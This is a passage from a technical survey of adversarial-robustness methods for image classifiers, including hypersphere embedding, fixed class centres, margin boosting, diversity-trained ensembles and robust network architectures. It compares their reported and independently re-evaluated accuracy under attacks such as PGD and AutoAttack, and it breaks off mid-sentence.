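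This works less well for the images that the attack has pushed furthest. The cosine is steepest at 90° and flattens beyond that, so these images affect training less than those near the decision boundary. Pang and colleagues tried using −θ as the logit instead, because its slope is the same at every angle. Under 500-step PGD, it did slightly better than the cosine with PGD adversarial training (58.46% against 57.59%) and slightly worse with TRADES (60.43% against 60.75%).

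The class weights are normalised because attacks produce some mistakes more often than others. For example, an untargeted attack on a picture of a dog is more likely to produce "cat" than "plane". During training, weight vectors tend to grow longer for classes with more examples or easier ones, and the attacked images make the vectors fluctuate in length and direction. If only the direction counts, the network can't favour a class by lengthening its weight vector. The margin is meant to widen the angles between classes, much as a support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the data.

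### Results under different attacks

The main CIFAR-10 tests used WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers, and a perturbation budget of 0.031. They included PGD adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version. The feature attack in the table moves an image's internal features towards those of an image from another class. FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

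| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 86.75% | 53.97% | 51.63% | 52.38% | 51.23% |
| with hypersphere embedding | 86.19% | 59.36% | 57.59% | 52.88% | 54.45% |
| Logit pairing | 87.18% | 52.29% | 50.13% | 49.55% | 50.54% |
| with hypersphere embedding | 89.91% | 57.69% | 51.78% | 48.64% | 51.86% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 54.84% | 55.09% | 53.58% |
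| with hypersphere embedding | 84.88% | 62.02% | 60.75% | 58.13% | 53.50% |

The embedding raises the accuracy of PGD adversarial training by six points under 500-step PGD but by only half a point under the feature attack. TRADES gains about six points under 500-step PGD and three under the feature attack, but nothing under FAB. Since measured accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the fairest comparison uses the lowest figure for each network. By that measure, the embedding adds 1.65 points to PGD adversarial training, makes no real difference to TRADES and lowers the accuracy of logit pairing by almost a point.

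The paper also reports an attack labelled C&W, which left about 84% accuracy on the PGD-trained networks with and without the embedding. It must have been badly configured, because every other attack in the comparison reduced the accuracy of both to below 64%.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020), one reviewer agreed with the others that most improvements were "rather minor" but found them consistent across many settings.

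On ImageNet, Pang and colleagues used free adversarial training, which reduces computation by reusing each gradient calculation to update both the image and the weights. Adding hypersphere embedding raised accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 4/255 from 31.39% to 39.85% for a ResNet-50 and by seven to eight points for three larger networks. Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. These are the largest gains in the paper, but they were measured only against 10-step and 50-step PGD.

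Results on ordinary image corruption do not depend on whether an attack was strong enough. The ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded by blur, weather effects and similar changes, rose from 28.22% to 30.04%. However, its accuracy under Gaussian noise at the middle severity level fell from 29.74% to 24.49%.

### How bare cosines weaken PGD

The effect of the scale on an attack follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy. If pₗ is the probability that the network gives to a wrong class l, the gradient with respect to the image x is

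∇ₓL = −s · Σ pₗ · ∇ₓ(cos θ_y − cos θₗ),

summed over the wrong classes. Each term moves the image towards one wrong class, and pₗ sets how much that class counts.

With two classes there is only one term. In the example with cosines of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor s · p is about 0.31 at s = 1 and 0.00009 at s = 15. The gradient is over 3,000 times smaller at the larger scale, but PGD under the ℓ∞ norm takes the same step because it uses only the sign of each entry. The gradient's size affects the step only when the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

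With ten classes, the scale also changes the direction of the attack gradient. Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.5, its closest rival 0.4 and the other eight classes −0.1 each. At s = 1, the eight distant classes together count nearly five times as much as the rival in the gradient, so the attack mainly pushes the image towards classes it is unlikely to reach. At s = 15, the rival counts over 200 times as much as the other eight together. Pang and colleagues' argument for efficient attack steps relies on one wrong class dominating in this way. This cannot happen without scaling, because no class can then count more than e², or about 7.4, times as much as another.

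Their adaptive attack supports this explanation. When they ran PGD on the full training loss, including s and m, accuracy for PGD adversarial training with the embedding fell from 59.36% to 55.25% with 20 steps and from 57.59% to 52.54% with 500. The network without the embedding had 51.63% accuracy with 500 steps, so the embedding's gain there shrank from six points to 0.9. The drop must come from the scale s, because the margin m changes every pₗ by the same factor and doesn't affect the direction of the gradient.

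The ablation results are also consistent with the benefit coming from bounded logits. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy was 53.97% with no normalisation, 54.46% with only the features normalised, 53.93% with only the weights normalised, and 58.95% with both. If the benefit came from more efficient attacks in training or from attention to hard examples, normalising the features alone should have produced much of it. Instead, a large gain appeared only when both lengths were fixed. Fixing both is also necessary to bound the logits, which can otherwise grow without limit.

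The black-box tests used a different loss, the gap between the correct logit and the strongest wrong one, whose gradient direction doesn't depend on the scale. After 80 rounds of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, the embedding added only 0.3 points of accuracy to both PGD adversarial training and TRADES. These attacks were weak, leaving about 65% accuracy in each case, so the results are supporting evidence at most.

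The FAB results fit this account less well. FAB uses differences between logits, so the scale should not affect it, yet the gain under FAB was still 3.2 points with PGD adversarial training. Some of the improvement may therefore be real for that network.

Very large logits cause the opposite problem, a cross-entropy gradient that rounds to zero. Croce and Hein tested one such CIFAR-10 network, which kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate, so an evaluator who uses the cross-entropy loss should try several scales.

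### Tests with AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on two PGD-trained networks with hypersphere embedding. WRN-34-10 kept 53.16% accuracy, and the deeper WRN-34-20 kept 53.74%, the best published result at the time without extra training data. They did not report AutoAttack results for the same networks without hypersphere embedding, so these figures don't show how much the embedding contributed.

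Two later papers used hypersphere embedding as a baseline for their own methods: *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) and *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Both used the scale and margin that Pang and colleagues had recommended.

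| Source | Data and network | Training | AutoAttack, without embedding | AutoAttack, with embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | PGD | 51.80% | 51.65% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 53.06% | 52.11% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 23.89% | 23.55% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 24.65% | 24.10% |
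| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 48.20% | 47.29% |
| Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 24.98% | 25.73% |

Under AutoAttack, adding the embedding lowered accuracy slightly in five of the six comparisons and never changed it by more than a percentage point. Under 500-step PGD, accuracy in the first row had risen from 51.83% to 57.49%. The two attacks give almost the same accuracy for that row's network without the embedding, but PGD overstates robust accuracy by nearly six points when the embedding is added.

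Some of Fakorede and colleagues' baseline figures under PGD exactly match those in the 2020 paper, so their table may combine copied results with new ones. The ResNet-18 tests used settings that Pang and colleagues had chosen for a larger network, so better tuning might recover a little accuracy. But none of these six comparisons suggests that the embedding adds several points of robust accuracy.

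If the training code follows the paper's formulas, the attack inside adversarial training also uses bare cosines and has the same weakness as the PGD test. The network would then train on somewhat easier adversarial examples than it should, which could explain the small losses.

### Fixed centres on a sphere

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) placed the classes on a sphere a year before the hypersphere paper. They fixed the class centres before training and dropped the softmax from the training loss. Their claim was bolder: they said these changes made a network considerably more robust even without adversarial training.

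They started from earlier work suggesting that robust learning needs far more data than ordinary learning. They hoped to use the existing data better by packing each class's features tightly together, so that every training image would have many close neighbours of its own class. Softmax cross-entropy works against this, because a network can often lower this loss by moving features further and further out.

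They gave each class l a fixed centre μₗ of length 10 and chose the directions to make the smallest angle between any two centres as large as possible. They called these Max-Mahalanobis centres. With ten classes, the best arrangement puts every pair about 96.4° apart. The training loss is half the squared distance from the features to the correct centre,

L = ½ ‖z − μ_y‖²,

and the network predicts the class with the nearest centre. In hypersphere embedding, by contrast, the class directions are learned and the feature length is fixed.

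With ordinary training, this network kept 24.8% accuracy under untargeted 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 3.6% for the standard loss. Centres in random directions gave 18.4%, so most of the apparent benefit came from the new loss and the rest from the careful spacing. When Pang and colleagues added adversarial training with targeted PGD, accuracy was 47.8% with the standard loss and 53.5% with the new one.

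The results at a larger budget should have raised suspicion. Doubling ε to 16/255 lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network with the standard loss from 47.8% to 16.0%. With the fixed centres, accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%. A network that loses so little accuracy when the attacker may change each pixel twice as much is probably masking its gradients.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the network's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This is because each logit is the negative squared distance to a class centre, and two centres of length 10 that are 96.4° apart have a squared distance of 222. For features of length 10, such a network is equivalent to a cosine classifier with a scale of 200. The softmax then gives the wrong classes probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁶, which the computer rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

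Dividing the logits by a large constant helped a little, reducing accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the cross-entropy and attacked the distances directly. For each wrong class i in turn, they minimised

‖z − μᵢ‖²,

which moves the features straight towards that class's centre. This left less than 0.5% accuracy at ε = 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation had no adaptive attack, but Pang and colleagues describe a targeted attack with essentially the same loss as theirs, which left 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps. The main difference is probably that Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes for each image and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. This makes the attack stronger because an image that is hard to get misclassified as "plane" may be easy to get misclassified as "cat".

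Croce and Hein confirmed the break with AutoAttack, measuring 0.00% accuracy for the network without adversarial training. The adversarially trained version kept 43.48%, well below the 55.0% originally reported and about the same as the 44.04% of the Mądry network, which used the standard loss. The fixed centres appear to have hindered the usual attacks without making the adversarially trained network more robust.

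### Angular penalties and learned prototypes

Fakorede and colleagues kept the normalised last layer but argued that existing training methods made poor use of the angles. Their method, Angular-AT, trains on PGD examples with a scale of 15 and no margin, and adds two penalties to the loss:

0.55 · (θ′_y)² + 0.48 · (1/K) Σᵢ max over j ≠ i of cos(Wᵢ, Wⱼ).

θ′_y is the angle between the attacked image's features and the weight vector of the correct class, and K is the number of classes. The squared angle draws attacked images back towards their own class. Its slope keeps growing with the angle, so it has most effect on the images that the cosine loss neglects. The other penalty takes each class's highest cosine with any other class and averages these values, which pushes neighbouring classes apart.

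On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, they measured the effect of each penalty:

| Loss | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.34% | 50.97% |
| Squared angle to the correct class | 61.52% | 53.10% |
| Separation between classes | 63.37% | 51.15% |
| Both | 63.28% | 52.69% |

The squared angle adds about two points under AutoAttack but slightly lowers accuracy under PGD. Separating the classes helps under PGD but makes almost no difference under AutoAttack. As a result, the version that performs best under AutoAttack ranks last of the four under PGD. The full method reaches 52.69% robust accuracy, compared with 51.80% for plain PGD adversarial training and 53.06% for plain TRADES. Its clean accuracy of 86.52% is about two points higher than that of TRADES.

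The finding about separation is a problem for this approach, since one of its main aims was to widen the angles between classes. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues measured the angle between each class's weight vector and that of the nearest other class, then averaged these angles over the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Their method, Adv-DPNP, uses one learned vector per class, called a prototype, as both the class weight and the target for that class's features. The prototypes have a fixed length, and the loss pulls features towards the correct prototype while pushing neighbouring prototypes apart. Only clean images update the prototypes, so attacks during training can't shift them.

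| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Average angle to nearest class | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.24° | 94.39% | 0.00% |
| PGD adversarial training | 73.85° | 83.78% | 48.20% |
| PGD with hypersphere embedding | 83.42° | 80.28% | 47.29% |
| TRADES | 80.31° | 81.38% | 49.00% |
| Adv-DPNP | 95.32° | 84.63% | 49.18% |

Hypersphere embedding widened the angles between class vectors by almost ten degrees, but robust accuracy fell by a point and clean accuracy by 3.5 points. The ordinarily trained network also had well-separated classes, yet it had no robustness. Wide gaps between class vectors give little protection if an attacker can move an image's features across them with a small change to the pixels.

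Adv-DPNP comes close to the widest possible spacing of 96.4°, but it beats TRADES under AutoAttack by only 0.18 points, which is too small to mean much without repeated training runs. Its clean accuracy improves more clearly, by 3.25 points over TRADES and 0.85 over PGD adversarial training. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also attacked it using its own training loss, which lowered accuracy under PGD only from 53.68% to 53.39%. On CIFAR-100, its average angle was wider than that of hypersphere embedding (89.90° compared with 73.39°), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly lower (25.39% compared with 25.73%).

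## Margin boosting and other ways to train robust ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks into one prediction, usually by averaging or voting. Researchers hope that a change to the image that fools one network will not fool the others, but adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained separately on the same task. They have tried two main ways to make the networks fail on different perturbations. Boosting trains the networks in sequence, each correcting the earlier ones, while diversity training trains them together and penalises them for being alike. Boosting combined with adversarial training has added two or three points of robust accuracy under PGD, while diversity training without adversarial training has added very little robustness against strong attacks.

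### How boosting works

Strictly, boosting is a family of algorithms that build an ensemble one model at a time. Many papers use the word loosely to mean improving. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, for example, trains a single network.

Boosting starts by giving every training example the same weight. After training a model, it raises the weight of the examples that the model got wrong, then trains the next model on the reweighted data. At the end the models vote, often with more votes for the more accurate ones. AdaBoost, the best-known version, sets the new weights so that the latest model would score exactly 50% on them, which means the next model can't do well by repeating the same answers. For example, if the first model misclassifies three examples out of ten, those three then weigh 1/6 each and the other seven 1/14 each.

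The individual models can be inaccurate. With two classes, each model only has to classify slightly more than half of the examples by weight correctly, but the training method must produce such a model for any weights. A method that does this is called a weak learner, and boosting can provably turn it into an ensemble that makes no errors on the training data.

### Boosting with robust weak learners

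In *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) extended this theory to images under attack. They score a model on each training image paired with one wrong class. The score is +1 if some permitted perturbation makes the model choose that wrong class, −1 if the model gives the correct answer under every permitted perturbation, and 0 otherwise. For any weighting of the pairs, a robust weak learner must produce a model whose weighted average score is at most −γ, where γ is a fixed positive number. They proved that if such a learner exists, some weighted vote of its models classifies every training image correctly under every permitted perturbation.

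The result covers only training images and assumes a learner that nobody has shown to exist for CIFAR-10, so it is weaker than the word "provable" in the title may suggest. PGD can't confirm that a network meets the requirement either, because it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Checking every wrong class separately would take nine attacks per CIFAR-10 image. Abernethy and colleagues therefore require the model to be robust on more than half of the training images, by weight. This condition is simpler and stricter, and checking it takes only one attack per image. It is demanding for a "weak" model, since adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are often robust on only about half of the test images, even without extra weight on the hard ones.

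Their practical algorithm adds one network at a time to a running total of scores. It trains each new network with PGD so that the new total has low loss on attacked images. To save memory and time, it computes the earlier networks' scores only once, on the clean image, so the attack used in training doesn't account for how the perturbation would change those scores.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, five boosted ResNet-32 networks kept 47.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, compared with 46% for a single, much deeper ResNet-110. Five ResNet-20 networks kept 45.6%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the ResNet-32 ensemble kept 38.1% and a single ResNet-50 kept 35.4%. Abernethy and colleagues reported that the ensembles took a fraction of the single network's training time. This is a clearer advantage than the small gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

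### The robust margin of a vote

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, require less of each model. They start from the margin of a weighted vote on an image x with correct class y:

margin = (share of votes for y) − (largest share for any other class).

The margin lies between −1 and 1, and the vote is correct when the margin is positive. The robust margin is the smallest margin over all training images and all permitted perturbations. If the robust margin is positive, no permitted perturbation can make the ensemble misclassify a training image.

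Suppose there are two classes, one image and three models with equal votes. Perturbations A, B and C each fool a different model:

| Perturbation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | 1/3 |
| B | right | wrong | right | 1/3 |
| C | right | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| D | wrong | wrong | right | −1/3 |

If the attacker can use only perturbations A, B and C, the correct class always gets two votes out of three and the robust margin is 1/3. The ensemble is therefore robust even though none of its models is robust alone. Equal votes maximize this margin, because a model with more than a third of the votes would lower the margin under the perturbation that fools it.

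Perturbation D fools two models at once, so the ensemble fails. Changing the weights can't fix this, because if model 3 has a share w of the votes, the margin is 1 − 2w under C and 2w − 1 under D, and at most one can be positive. The ensemble needs a fourth model that withstands both C and D. If the perturbations that fool the fourth model fool none of the others, then weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3 bring the robust margin back to 1/3.

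The example with A, B and C also shows how the two theories differ. Abernethy and colleagues' condition fails because each model has a perturbation that fools it. Zhang and colleagues only require that, for any weighting of the perturbations, some model does better than chance. This holds here because at least one of A, B and C must have a weight of a third or less, and the model it fools is right on the other two, which together have a weight of at least two thirds.

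Zhang and colleagues proved that their condition holds exactly when some weighted vote is robust on the whole training set, so no boosting method could succeed under a weaker condition. This equivalence also means that the theorem can't show whether real networks meet the condition, because that is the same question as whether a robust vote exists.

### The game between ensemble and attacker

Finding the best weights is a two-player game. One player chooses the weights to make the margin large, and the other chooses the image, the wrong class and the perturbation to make it small:

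max over weights, min over (x, y, y′, δ) of [share of votes for y at x + δ] − [share for y′ at x + δ].

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, MRBoost, plays this game in rounds:

1. Give every combination of image, wrong class and perturbation the same weight.
2. Find the model that does best on the weighted combinations.
3. Multiply a combination's weight by e^η if the new model chose the wrong class in question, and by e^(−η) if it chose the correct one.
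4. Repeat for T rounds, then give all T models an equal vote.

If model 1 in the example comes first, A then has e^(2η) times the weight of B or C, so the next model's training puts more emphasis on withstanding A. The weights cover all permitted perturbations, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses one attacked version of each image at a time.

With η at most 1/(2√T), the ensemble's robust margin after T rounds is within

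3 · |log(nKV)| / √T

of the best possible, where n is the number of training images, K the number of classes and V the volume of the set of permitted perturbations. This bound is far too loose to be useful for images. V is an extremely small number, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. At ε = 8/255, it would take about 650 million rounds to bring the bound below 1, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments used five.

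The theorem also assumes that each round finds the best possible model, which training a neural network does not guarantee. It applies only to training images, and a large margin on those may not carry over to new images. Evidence from ordinary boosting is mixed. *Boosting Revisited* (2025), which compared methods that boost decision trees, found that margins could not fully explain the differences in performance.

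MRBoost.NN, the version for neural networks, makes several changes to keep the computation manageable. It replaces the weights over all perturbations with a single PGD attack per image. The attack targets the current ensemble, including the network being trained. Each new network can start from the previous network's weights. MRBoost.NN also replaces the count of right and wrong votes, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth loss.

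### The margin cross-entropy loss

For logits g, correct class y and wrong class y′, the margin cross-entropy loss (MCE) is

MCE(g, y, y′) = CE(g, y) + CE(−g, y′),

where CE is the usual cross-entropy. The added term reverses the sign of every logit and treats the wrong class as the right answer, so it rewards a low logit for y′. In practice, Zhang and colleagues average it over all the wrong classes. The average is smallest when the correct class is far ahead and all the wrong classes have equal logits, so training pushes down hardest on the strongest rival. With only two classes, MCE is exactly twice the cross-entropy and changes nothing.

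The loss also works for a single network. Zhang and colleagues added it to five forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using WRN-34-10 and ε = 8/255. The five were PGD training; TRADES; MART, which gives more weight to images the network classifies with low confidence; GAIR, which also reweights the images; and AWP, which trains against small changes to both the image and the network's weights.

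| Training | Clean, original loss | Clean, with MCE | AutoAttack, original loss | AutoAttack, with MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.31% | 85.56% | 50.13% | 52.07% |
| TRADES | 83.25% | 84.76% | 51.92% | 52.40% |
| MART | 83.12% | 83.65% | 50.85% | 52.81% |
| GAIR | 83.91% | 84.55% | 44.04% | 44.22% |
| AWP | 85.32% | 84.97% | 53.67% | 54.69% |

Robust accuracy rose in all five cases, by 0.2 to 2 points, with little change in clean accuracy. The extra computation is negligible, since an epoch (one pass through the training data) with a ResNet-18 took 72 seconds instead of 71. The gain in robust accuracy holds under AutoAttack, unlike most of the gain from hypersphere embedding. Testing with AutoAttack matters because GAIR had the highest accuracy of the five under 100-step PGD (58.97% without MCE and 61.93% with it) but the lowest under AutoAttack.

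Some of the improvement may come from weak baselines. Compared with the AutoAttack baselines that Fakorede and colleagues measured for the same architecture, MCE adds only 0.3 points to PGD training, and TRADES does better without MCE.

### How much the ensemble adds

Zhang and colleagues then boosted five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with 100 epochs of training for each. They compared MRBoost.NN with their own implementation of Abernethy and colleagues' algorithm, which uses the ordinary cross-entropy. They also tried two ways of training each new network, either on its own loss or on the loss of the whole ensemble. In the results below, every new network started from the previous one's weights, and the attack was 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255:

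| Loss | Each new network minimises | Clean, five networks | PGD, one network | PGD, five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | its own loss | 85.81% | 51.04% | 52.52% |
| Cross-entropy | the ensemble's loss | 82.78% | 50.97% | 53.28% |
| MCE | its own loss | 86.16% | 51.92% | 54.42% |
| MCE | the ensemble's loss | 84.62% | 51.68% | 54.00% |

The best ensemble is 3.4 points more robust than one network trained with cross-entropy. When each network minimises its own loss, going from one network to five adds 1.5 points with cross-entropy and 2.5 with MCE, while switching from cross-entropy to MCE adds 0.9 points for one network and 1.9 for five. The ensemble therefore contributes somewhat more than the loss, and combining them adds more than the sum of their separate gains. For a single network, the individual and ensemble losses are identical, so the small differences in the one-network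 column, up to about a quarter of a point, give a rough idea of the noise.

Clean accuracy improved even more, from 81.34% with one network to 86.16% with five. This is unusual because most methods that raise robust accuracy lower clean accuracy or leave it about the same.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether one large model would do as well. Five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly, as a single wide model, had 51.73% accuracy under PGD, and a ResNet-152 with slightly more weights had 52.32%. Both were trained with cross-entropy, so they should be compared with the cross-entropy ensembles, which had 52.52% and 53.28%. Training the networks in sequence seems to help a little. But the comparison lacks a control in which five networks are adversarially trained independently and their outputs averaged, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires boosting.

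More importantly, Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on single networks and tested the ensembles with nothing stronger than 20-step PGD. AutoAttack would have been straightforward to run on the ensembles, because an average of logits is deterministic and differentiable. WRN-34-10 with PGD training lost three to four points when they switched from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack. A similar drop would leave the best ensemble at about 50% or 51%.

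The ensemble also takes a lot of compute to train and run. At 72 seconds per epoch, five rounds of 100 epochs take ten hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Training probably takes longer than that, because the attack in later rounds also has to run through all the earlier networks. Each prediction takes five times as much compute as with one ResNet-18.

### Adaptive diversity promoting

Diversity training aims at a similar result without adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposes training the networks in an ensemble to predict the same right answer but differ in which wrong answer they rank next. An adversarial example that moves one network towards "cat" might then move another towards "truck".

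Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains the networks together and adds a reward to the usual loss:

α · H(F) + β · log det(MᵀM).

F is the average of the networks' predicted probabilities, and H is its entropy, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. Each column of M is one network's predicted probabilities with the correct class removed and the rest scaled to length 1. The determinant is 1 if the columns are all perpendicular and 0 if two are identical. Without the entropy term, each network would put all its probability on the correct class and leave nothing to diversify.

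For a picture of a dog, three networks might each give "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first could split the remaining 0.3 among car, frog and ship, the second among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse.

ADP reduced the clean-image error of an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 from 6.78% to 6.56%. Accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 23.4% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01, about a third of the standard perturbation limit. Training took about 10% longer than for an ordinary ensemble.

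Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP that would mask gradients, and suspected that the attacks had simply stopped too early. The original PGD took ten steps of ε/10 from a random start. Each pixel could therefore move by at most ε, although the permitted range is 2ε wide, so a pixel that started near the wrong edge could not reach the other one. They took the released networks and strengthened the attack in stages:

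| Attack at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original 10-step PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel & Bethge attack repeated | 0% |

The Brendel & Bethge attack starts from an image that the ensemble already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, so it can succeed where PGD gets stuck. Most of the ensemble's apparent robustness had already disappeared when PGD was run properly, before this attack was used. ADP's reward depends only on predictions for training images, so it does not limit how those predictions change when an attacker perturbs the image.

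Two other ensembles among the thirteen defences also failed. One trained many two-way classifiers, each on a different random split of the classes, and chose the class whose code best matched their outputs. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at ε = 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to below 5% by bypassing some numerically unstable steps in the implementation and trying every wrong class as a target. The other, EMPIR, combined networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. A 100-step PGD attack on the average of their probabilities reduced accuracy to 1.5%. Zhang and colleagues later broke a boosting-style ensemble that picks one of two networks at random for each prediction.

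### DVERGE and TRS

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tries to separate the networks' weaknesses directly. It builds on the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that tiny pixel changes can alter. DVERGE takes two training images, a source and a target, and changes the source's pixels within a small limit until a hidden layer of one network produces nearly the same output as it does for the target. If the source is a ship and the target a dog, the result still looks like a ship, but that network tends to classify it as a dog. DVERGE then trains the other networks to classify it as a ship. The networks take turns, so each trains on examples made to fool the others but never on those made to fool itself.

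This made adversarial examples transfer much less often. With three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. With GAL, an earlier method that pushes the networks' gradients apart, over 80% transferred between two of the three networks.

Low transfer did not make the ensemble robust to a white-box attacker, who can attack all the networks together. Without adversarial training, DVERGE's white-box robustness was "quite low", as Yang and colleagues put it. Adding adversarial training helped, but at larger budgets the combination was less robust to white-box attacks than adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that networks of limited size have to choose between learning robust features and diverse non-robust ones. The combination had higher clean accuracy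 and withstood transfer attacks better, which may matter more when attackers can't see the weights.

Diverse gradients offer an ensemble limited protection. Suppose two networks have perpendicular loss gradients. Under an ℓ2 budget, a step halfway between the two gradients still raises each network's loss about 71% as fast as a step aimed at that network alone. With three perpendicular gradients, the figure is 58%.

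*TRS* (2021) contains a formal version of this point. For a small ℓ2 budget, it proves that the probability of a targeted attack transferring between two networks is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ).

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the networks' average losses on clean images, and ℓ is the lowest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's target class on a clean image. B is the maximum length of the gradients, S is their highest cosine similarity, and β limits how quickly they change from one image to another. Going from identical gradients (S = 1) to perpendicular ones (S = 0) lowers the factor after εB only from 2 to 1.71. Smaller and smoother gradients, meaning a lower B and β, also tighten the bound.

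The TRS training method therefore has two penalties. One is the absolute cosine similarity between two networks' gradients. The other searches around each training image for the point where the gradients are longest, and penalises their length there. The paper compares it with other ensembles on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD:

| Training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 8.3% | 0.6% |
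| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient similarity penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity penalty and gradient length at the image itself | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Making the gradients perpendicular did not help by itself. The largest improvement came from searching for the worst nearby point, the step most like adversarial training. Even so, TRS kept only 15.1% accuracy at ε = 0.02, about 5/255. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which has a different architecture, kept about three times that accuracy at the larger ε of 8/255 under 20-step PGD.

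### An ensemble inside one network

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a defence that builds an ensemble from the layers of a single network. It shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds random noise, enlarges each copy to the original size and adds noise again. The network receives all the copies stacked together. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each produce logits. The defence combines these with CrossMax, a rule meant to be harder to attack than a plain average. The released code also varies the contrast and colours at random.

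Within months, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used adaptive attacks to cut the defence's robust accuracy well below the original figures. The defence's random noise and CrossMax can both hinder standard attacks. An attacker can counter the noise with EOT and, as in BPDA, replace CrossMax with a plain average when computing gradients.

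## Residual networks and vision transformers designed for robustness

Most of the designs described so far add something unusual to a network to make it harder to fool. Other researchers have studied which ordinary design choices make adversarially trained networks more robust. These networks are deterministic and have useful gradients, so AutoAttack works on them as intended, and most of the reported gains were measured with it. A better residual network adds up to about three and a half points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and six to nine on ImageNet. Extra training data and longer training add far more on CIFAR-10, so it is hard to tell how much of a new record is due to the architecture.

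### Width and depth

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, called a channel, and the number of channels is the layer's width. A residual network groups its layers into blocks and adds each block's input x to the output F(x) of the block's layers. The layers then only have to learn the correction F, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The blocks form stages, and each new stage usually halves the height and width of the maps and doubles the number of channels.

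Most work on adversarial training uses the WideResNet (WRN), a residual network from 2016 with extra channels. WRN-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and 16 times as many channels as the basic version. Mądry and colleagues showed that larger networks withstand attacks better, but not whether the extra weights should go into width or depth.

*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the conflicting answers that followed. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that a WideResNet became more robust when its last stage had fewer blocks or channels. The paper attributed this to a lower Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposed scaling depth and width together in a fixed ratio. Another group found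 no clear relationship between robustness and either depth or width. Nearly all of this work used WideResNets on CIFAR-10.

Peng and colleagues looked for a rule that would also work on ImageNet and with any number of stages. They defined a network's width-depth ratio as

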